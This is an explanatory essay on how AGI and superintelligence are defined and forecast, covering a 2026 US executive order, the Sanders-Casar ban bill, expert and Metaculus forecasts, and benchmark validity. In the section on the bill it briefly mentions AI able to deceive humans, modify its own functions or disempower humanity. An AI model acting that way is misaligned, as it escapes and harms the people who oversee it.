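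The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump legislative language that defines "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The order does not say whether the proposal will be public, and no public version appears to have come out by early December. Only Congress can change the statute. The law firm Wiley points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the review could reach laws on research funding, technical standards and chips. If Congress put Bostrom's threshold into all of them, those laws would stop applying to the ordinary AI systems they now cover.

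On 28 November Trump criticised a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial intelligence" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, would soon make "super intelligence" the mandatory term. IBTimes UK reports that the SEC had announced no formal change by the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies that keep the old term in their filings, but a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. The Russian news site 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), relaying a 2 December article in *The Atlantic*, adds that an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC cannot force companies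 to use particular wording. A former head of one of the SEC's divisions doubted that it could enforce the change even if it used all its powers.

Government agencies and companies are adopting the term without being required to. The Food and Drug Administration adopted it in public communications on 16 November and said that companies had no new obligations. The Pentagon renamed its AI office, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI. Counts of how often officials or companies mention superintelligence will therefore show a steep rise from the autumn of 2026 that is unrelated to what the systems can do.

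### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed their threshold for superintelligence within a month. Their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which preceded the bill, covered any AI system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that developers could easily modify to reach that level. The press release for the bill they introduced on 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The later wording excludes systems that only match humans and replaces "a broad range" of domains with "most".

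Both versions also count a system as superintelligent if it has sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes this part of the bill as covering a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Good and Bostrom have no equivalent criterion. They define superintelligence by ability alone, whether or not the system harms anyone. Under the bill, a system with a limited range of skills could qualify if those were the skills needed to seize power.

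The ban would be permanent. A separate pause on other advanced systems would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

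### Three systems under the definitions

Three hypothetical systems show how much these meanings differ. The first is a spam filter that learned its job from examples. The second equals an ordinary adult at most desk work. The third is better at mathematics than any living person but weak at everything else.

| System | Order 14434 | Bill, early summary | Bill as introduced | Bostrom (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
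| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal to an ordinary adult at most desk work | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No, for a single copy at human speed |
| Beyond every mathematician, weak elsewhere | Yes | No | No, unless branches of mathematics count as domains | No |

A spam filter meets every part of the statutory definition. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It takes in messages, applies a model produced by automated analysis, and decides where each message goes. It therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" for a federal agency, though it would not under Good's or Bostrom's definition.

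The office system is hard to classify under the bill. The early summary required only that a system "match" humans, so the office system would qualify if "human" means an ordinary adult and desk work counts as a broad range. The sponsors would then have banned something close to AGI under its weaker definitions. The wording of the bill as introduced seems to exclude the system, but a court would have to decide what "performance" includes. If it includes speed, a system that writes a report only as well as a clerk, but in one minute instead of one hour, would exceed the clerk's performance. Bostrom's definition excludes a single copy working at a human pace, but millions of fast copies that worked together well might count as a group superintelligence.

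Under both the bill and Bostrom's definition, as under most definitions of general intelligence, the mathematician's skill in one field is not enough. The second half of the bill could still apply in unusual circumstances. A system that found a quick way to break the encryption that protects banks and governments would be dangerous, but it would also have to be able to plan and carry out an attack, and a system that is weak outside mathematics would probably fail at that.

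### Claims that the singularity has arrived

Some technology executives said in 2026 that AI had already passed a related threshold, the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* describes it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI said so a few weeks after Musk did, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken in May of the "foothills of the singularity". In June Altman had reportedly settled on 2030 as the year when AI would surpass human intelligence. Altman's two statements are consistent only if the singularity can begin before AI surpasses people, whereas in Good's account a machine surpasses people first and the explosion follows.

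The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word and that, as far as he knew, nobody else had asked them to. He then considered several meanings that other people have given it. He argued that technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off. He also argued that humans have not merged with computers, a meaning associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and that the future has not become impossible to foresee. To address another meaning, machines far more capable than any person, he listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do and judged that current systems can do at most two.

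Marcus's complaint about definitions is stronger than some of his tests. People could switch AI off, which shows that they keep a form of control, but The Week's definition concerns whether they can keep up with its improvement. He also points to companies that cut staff because of AI and then quietly hired again. This is evidence that the systems fall short as replacements for workers, but AI could still be speeding up AI research inside a few laboratories. The count of two out of ten is more relevant to superintelligence, though Marcus did the counting himself.

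Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to the whole comparison between humans and machines, arguing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI's abilities are uneven, which counts against the claim that it has overtaken humans as a whole. But Bostrom's definition is still meaningful, because a system far ahead of humans in nearly every domain would be ahead on nearly any scale.

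Bostrom himself was more guarded. He told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when the singularity happens, and compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing at the time. If he is right, Altman could not know that the singularity had already happened, and Marcus's observation that life looks much the same would not prove that it hadn't. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but said that current systems lack continual learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". That limitation is easier to check, and it is a large gap for a definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains.

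### Whether a rough term is good enough

Supporters of a ban can answer that the law has always used words without exact boundaries. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. People can argue about whether it covers roller skates, but it plainly covers cars. Many countries forbid reckless driving without defining it exactly, and they add a blood alcohol limit, which the police can measure. By the same reasoning, Congress could ban superintelligence without a perfect definition if everyone recognised the clear cases and officials had something measurable to act on.

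The bill's pause covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations, a figure also found in the European Union's AI Act. The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These criteria can apply well before anyone has to decide whether a machine outperforms people in most domains.

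Each stand-in can misclassify systems. Training computation measures the computing effort that went into a system, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they needed only a tenth as much, a system that once took 5 × 10^25 operations would take 5 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold. The deception criterion covers too many systems if officials read it literally, because a poker program that bluffs deceives humans.

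The bill also differs from reckless driving laws in when a judgment must be made. A court judges recklessness after the event, but the bill's sponsors fear that the first superintelligence might leave nobody able to enforce the law. Someone must therefore judge a system before it is complete, using tests of earlier, weaker versions. The bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Because it carries a prison sentence, it would also need a more exact boundary than a civil rule would. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

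A warning needs a less precise definition. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill on the grounds that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". A listener can take that seriously without knowing exactly where superintelligence begins, but speaker and listener must have the same clear examples in mind. Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" just after adopting the word as his name for AI in general. Casar replied the next day that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it, but Casar meant machines too powerful for humans to control.

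## How the definition and the question change the forecast date

Forecasters who define AGI or superintelligence differently naturally give different dates. More surprisingly, rewording a question can also shift a group of experts' combined forecast by decades, even when the target hardly changes.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Two of its questions concern when machines will overtake people at all work. One is about "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first wave, defines this as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 wave,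 defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation arrives when this is true of every occupation. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

In 2023 the researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but they didn't expect the chance that every occupation could be automated to reach 50% until 2116.

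These dates seem inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans and performs operations, and deals with whatever goes wrong. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation must therefore be automatable too, so occupations should get the same date as tasks or an earlier one. This holds even if a job also involves coordinating its separate tasks, because coordination is also a task.

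The gap has appeared in every wave of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts ran the newest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its results, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the earlier waves.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
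|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest wave don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and phrasing may contribute. The order of the questions could also contribute. In 2023, before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

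The form of the answer can also affect the date. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two versions of its questions, one asking for the probability of an event by fixed years and the other asking for the year when the event would reach a fixed probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

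Even then, the 2047 date is an aggregate calculated from the researchers' answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose that three researchers give AI a 90%, a 50% and a 4% chance of reaching some milestone by 2040. The median of their 50% dates is 2040, but the average of their probabilities for that year is 48%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% a little later.

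The wording of the question affects the forecast dates more than the trend since 2022. Between the 2022 and 2024 waves, the date for tasks moved 17 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 66 years earlier, so the researchers came to expect faster progress whichever question they answered. The latest figures have other limits. About 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. Staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. The replies are also two years old, so they don't reflect later AI developments.

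### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website whose users compete to make accurate forecasts, has two often-quoted questions that replace an abstract definition with a list of tests. The easier question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version, requires a single system to do four things:

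- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize, an award for typed conversation;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the system has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

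The harder question is about the date of the first "general" AI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and pass a programming test.

The forecast for the easier question has moved later while AI has improved. Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a copy of a betting market, records an old Metaculus median of 18 October 2025. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, 23 June 2028 in June 2026, and 23 August 2028 on 26 July 2026, so it moved 16 months later in less than a year. The median for the harder question moved much less, from February 2033 in June 2026 to October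 2032 in late July.

Most of the delay could come from the passage of time alone, without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. In August 2025, they gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026. The question was still open after that day, so the 25% had to move to later dates. If a forecaster spreads it in proportion to the probability those dates already had, the new median falls at the old 62.5% point, which lies between the old median of April 2027 and the old 75% point of June 2030. A straight line between those two dates puts it in November 2028, or somewhat earlier if the probability thins out over time. A forecaster who learned only that the question was still open would have ended up near the median that Metaculus showed in mid-2026.

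The tests help explain why the question is still open. A laboratory has little commercial reason to train its best model on an old video game. The SAT rule may even penalise progress, since a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten of the exams. One bettor on the market that Mantic copied bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and single-system requirements. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that an aggregate forecast can also move because different people are forecasting, even if no individual changes their mind.

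The Metaculus medians also conflict. In October 2025, the page for the easier question (Anthony, 2020) gave a median of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI. On a linked question, the median interval from then to the first superintelligent AI was 32.8 months, which implies a date around July 2030. But the same page listed a median of June 2033 for the first "general" AI, so superintelligence appeared to arrive three years before general intelligence. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 332 people had forecast the interval, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. The model car requirement is another likely cause, because a system could be far beyond people at intellectual work and still be unable to build one.

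### An 80% chance and a conditional date

Some forecasts give a date only on the assumption that the event happens at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also has superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the Institute asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that:

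- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation; and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

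A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the condition. The chance that AGI arrives by a given year is:

chance by year *t* = 0.8 × (chance by year *t*, if AGI arrives before 2100)

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A straight line between those points passes 62.5% in 2057 or 2058, about seven years later than the headline date.

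This is an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across different people's answers, and multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 40%. If it does arrive by then, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 90% and 30%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' unconditional chances for 2050 are 45%, 72% and 12%, with a median of 45%. An exact answer would require each person's full forecast.

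The Institute's definition is demanding, but in several ways less so than AI Impacts' "every task". It excludes physical work, requires only 90% of the tasks in each occupation and allows a machine to cost up to five times as much as a person. Its standard for the human comparison is higher, at the 90th percentile. The Institute's conditional median is eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042, although on balance its definition might be expected to give an earlier date. The choice of people to ask may therefore matter as much as the definition.

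A poll with a looser definition produced much earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. AGI already existed according to 22.3% of the researchers, while 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would exist by late 2031. The sample is small, and the percentages are shares of people rather than probabilities. The researchers who think AGI exists could still agree with the Institute's panel about what every current system can do.

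Forecasting what a panel will say is also different from forecasting what AI will do. If every forecaster is certain that 30% of panellists will describe progress as rapid, the chance that a majority will do so is close to zero, not 30%. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after readers noticed this kind of mistake. The AGI question avoids it by having forecasters directly estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. Even so, a system could meet the definition years before panellists agree that it does.

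### The mean, median and mode of a timeline

A timeline can be reduced to one date in several ways. The mode is the single most likely date, the median is the 50% date, and the mean is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by probability. An invented forecaster with seven possible answers shows how far apart they can be:

| Arrival | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
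| Probability | 25% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The mode is 2030. The median is 2040, because the probabilities add up to only 40% by 2035 and 55% by 2040. The mean is undefined, because "never" has no year to average. Leaving "never" out gives about 2048, but this is again a conditional date. Counting "never" as the year 3000 gives 2143, and counting it as the year 10,000 gives 2843. Since any chance of "never" causes this problem, careful forecasters report a median or a range, but someone who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median date.

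Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecaster look wrong. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, followed a path its writers considered most likely, but their medians were later. In the invented timeline, there is a 75% chance that the event does not come in the modal year, 2030, so the forecaster would expect that year to pass without it.

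### Which way past forecasts erred

The boldest public predictions have mostly been too early, in recent years as well as in the 1950s and 1960s. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 prominent predictions it tracked. It graded one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger is a small site that deliberately chooses the "loudest" predictions, and extreme claims are more likely to fail. "Join the workforce" is also vague, so that grade depends heavily on the grader's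 interpretation.

Forecasts of test scores have tended to err in the other direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, but AI reached 33%. The Institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The hard set has only 15 problems, so AI solved five, while the forecast implied about two. A system with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20. This result would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but the same error appears elsewhere.

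In spring 2026 the Institute's panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Todd, who serves on the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, at the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The largest error was in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, such as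 one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. If the Riemann proof of November 2026 counts, that estimate was about 28 years too late, though AI's credit is open to dispute because a human mathematician contributed to the proof.

Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding that others' forecasts were too slow suits his case. But he also reports results that don't support general underestimation. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

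The two sets of errors are compatible because the bold predictions that failed were mostly about AI replacing people in whole jobs or surpassing them altogether, while the forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about benchmark scores and revenue. A system can do much better than expected on programming problems and still be unable to take over a programmer's job, so underestimating benchmark progress doesn't directly imply an earlier date for AGI. But an expert who chose 2050 partly because she expected slow progress on benchmarks now has a reason to move her date earlier.

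A count of failed predictions today will also include more near dates than distant ones, even if the distant dates turn out to be just as wrong. This is because a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2025 can fail in 2026, but a prediction that it will take until 2050 can fail before then only if AGI comes early.

### Precise milestones that drift from their purpose

A prediction can't be proved wrong if its key term is undefined. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". The report also graded the previous year's ten predictions, counting two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the AGI prediction is the only one without a definition and asks how anyone will grade it. Some researchers would already mark it correct by the standards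 of the Cybernews poll, but the Forecasting Research Institute's standards would require a system that outperforms top professionals in every desk job.

The usual remedy is to forecast precise milestones, as Helen Toner recommends. This at least makes clear what people disagree about. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks, and puts the chance of the former arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

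Experts can disagree widely even when a question is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. They were answering the same question about an unusually clear event, so the difference came from their views about AI. Vague definitions can hide this kind of disagreement, and they can also make experts appear to disagree when they don't.

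A more serious objection is that precise milestones become worse measures of what people care about as AI gets close to them. The early version of Metaculus' easier question, for example, called a system that passed the four tests an "artificial general intelligence", and the name later became "weakly general AI". The tests looked like reasonable signs of broad ability when no system was close to passing them together. By 2026 AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the answer to a question that once stood for AGI could still depend on a video game. A milestone can also become too easy if developers learn to pass the chosen tests without producing the broad ability the tests were supposed to indicate.

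Question writers can reduce the drift by comparing machines with human performance in a fixed year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. If AI helps workers do much better in 2035, the standard machines must meet therefore stays the same. But by then, judges may have little evidence of how well people worked in 2019.

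Another approach is to let people decide whether an unexpected system meets the purpose of the question. Metaculus' early version called for a vote by the question's author and two AI experts, and the Institute relies on its panel. Such judges can ignore technicalities, but they bring back some of the vagueness that the precise wording removed. One user of the market that Mantic copied refused to bet because its outcome depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the user considered biased.

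Drift in a definition does less harm if forecasters give a second probability for the consequence they care about. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI can do all the programming at a leading laboratory by 2030, and a 50% chance that, if so, research there becomes ten times faster within a year. Together they imply a 30% chance of both. If AI later gets close to the programming milestone and research hardly speeds up, the forecaster can lower the second probability and leave the definition alone. Metaculus's easier question had no second probability, so its later median date doesn't show whether forecasters expect powerful AI to take longer or only expect that nobody will try to meet the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement.

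## Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Many precise milestones are test scores. A score measures performance on one set of questions, but people who report it usually also name an ability, such as "reasoning" or "software engineering". The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

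### From a score to an ability

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) works out what evidence different claims need. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a model gets 90% of them right.

The most modest claim is that the model can answer questions of this kind. Salaudeen and colleagues call this a claim about a criterion, meaning something testers can measure directly. It needs content validity, meaning the questions cover the subject they are supposed to cover. If GPQA had many questions on quantum mechanics and hardly any on ecology, the 90% would be weak evidence about ecology. The claim also needs external validity, meaning the result holds in other conditions, such as when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one.

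A stronger claim is that the model would pass the qualifying exam for a doctorate. This claim needs criterion validity, which here means that GPQA scores predict results on that exam. Testers could check this by giving both tests to the same models. Experts do much better than non-experts on GPQA, which suggests that it tests specialised knowledge, but Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the original GPQA paper that scores predict later results on other specialised exams. If there were good evidence that GPQA scores predict qualifying exam results, a university could trust the prediction without a theory of how the model gets its answers.

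A claim that the model can reason scientifically is harder to support. Reasoning is a construct, an abstract ability that nobody can measure directly, so a test of it needs construct validity. The parts of the test should match the parts of the ability, and scores should agree with those on other reasoning tests and agree less with those on tests of other abilities, such as memory. This last check is especially important for a language model, which might reach 90% largely by recall because its training data contains more textbooks than any student could read. Inferring from a GPQA score that the model can diagnose patients accurately also requires assuming that scientific reasoning carries over to medicine and is enough for a correct diagnosis.

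The distinction also limits what critics can conclude. Evidence that GPQA does not isolate reasoning is not evidence that a model is bad at answering graduate-level science questions. But claims about AGI or superintelligence are nearly always about constructs such as reasoning, for which evidence is hardest to get.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks supply this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper,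 one reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its designers claimed.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. So about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a popular account by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, says that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, which is true only if some of the contested definitions count as unclear. A contested definition can still be useful. People disagree about what makes a model "harmless", for example, but a benchmark designer who states one meaning lets readers decide whether it suits their purpose.

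Many designers also chose tasks because they were easy to get, a practice called convenience sampling. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only this method and another 27.0% used it for part of the set. Bean and colleagues cite a benchmark that reuses questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Students sit that exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on the benchmark does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

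Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, readers can mistake chance differences for progress. On a 200-question test, two models that would each get 80% right in the long run will differ by four percentage points or more about a third of the time.

The review reports its figures more precisely than its method supports. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it counts obscure benchmarks the same as famous ones. It is therefore better evidence about research habits than about the few benchmarks that get news coverage.

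Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems written in words:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Its designers define it, but do not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning. |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic can spoil a sound solution. The scoring could accept an expression and calculate the result itself. |
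| Use representative tasks | The question writers worked from varied prompts. Reworded copies of the questions would make the test more robust. |
| Admit the limits of reused material | The designers wrote new questions, so the problem does not arise. |
| Prepare for contamination | It has no secret reserve of questions, and models do significantly worse on a new set of similar ones. |
| Compare models statistically | The designers report several runs and the spread between them. |
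| Analyse the errors | The designers did not. Other researchers later did, and used the results to improve models. |
| Justify the test | The designers explain how it improves on earlier sets, but not how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general. |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of grade-school mathematics, and that people who treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning" need to explain the connection.

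### The objection to "general" benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

Raji and colleagues' main cases were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE's creators presented it as a general evaluation of language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. They also complain that designers assembled "general" benchmarks from whatever was available instead of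 starting from a theory of the ability. Earlier shared tests, such as those for speech recognition in the 1980s, had a narrower aim, so a designer only had to ask whether the test resembled the practical job the machine would do.

Finiteness is the weaker part of this argument. A poll of a thousand people can represent a country if the pollsters draw names at random from a list of its population. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, so a test designer cannot draw a random sample of them. Legg and Hutter's formula defines a complete set of environments, but nobody can calculate it. Designers can instead sample from a smaller population, such as all the tasks a firm's accountants did last year, but the result then supports a claim only about accountancy. Raji and colleagues would not object to this narrower claim, because they accept that benchmarks are useful and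 object to calling them general.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A simpler fault in some benchmarks is that their tasks or answer keys are wrong. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. It then writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests from the project. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as "SWE-bench Verified".

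OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tasks remained in the benchmark. The company took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task didn't ask for. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

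OpenAI audited tasks that its model often failed, where faults are more common, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks it did not audit may include more. If passing those 82 requires luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer with neither would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have been partly due to this limit on achievable scores.

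A simple formula shows how faulty tasks distort a score:

score = (1 − *b*) × *a* + *b* × *g*

Here *b* is the share of broken tasks, *a* is the system's success rate on sound tasks, and *g* is the rate at which it passes broken ones. Suppose 30% of the tasks are broken. If their tests reject every correct answer, *g* is zero, and a system that solves 90% of sound tasks scores 63%. If the answers to them have leaked, *g* can be as high as 100%, in which case the same system scores 93%. A weaker system that solves half of the sound tasks scores 35% in the first case and 65% in the second. Overly strict tests therefore lower the scores of the strongest systems most, which flattens the trend in scores as AI improves, while leaked answers inflate the scores of weak systems most.

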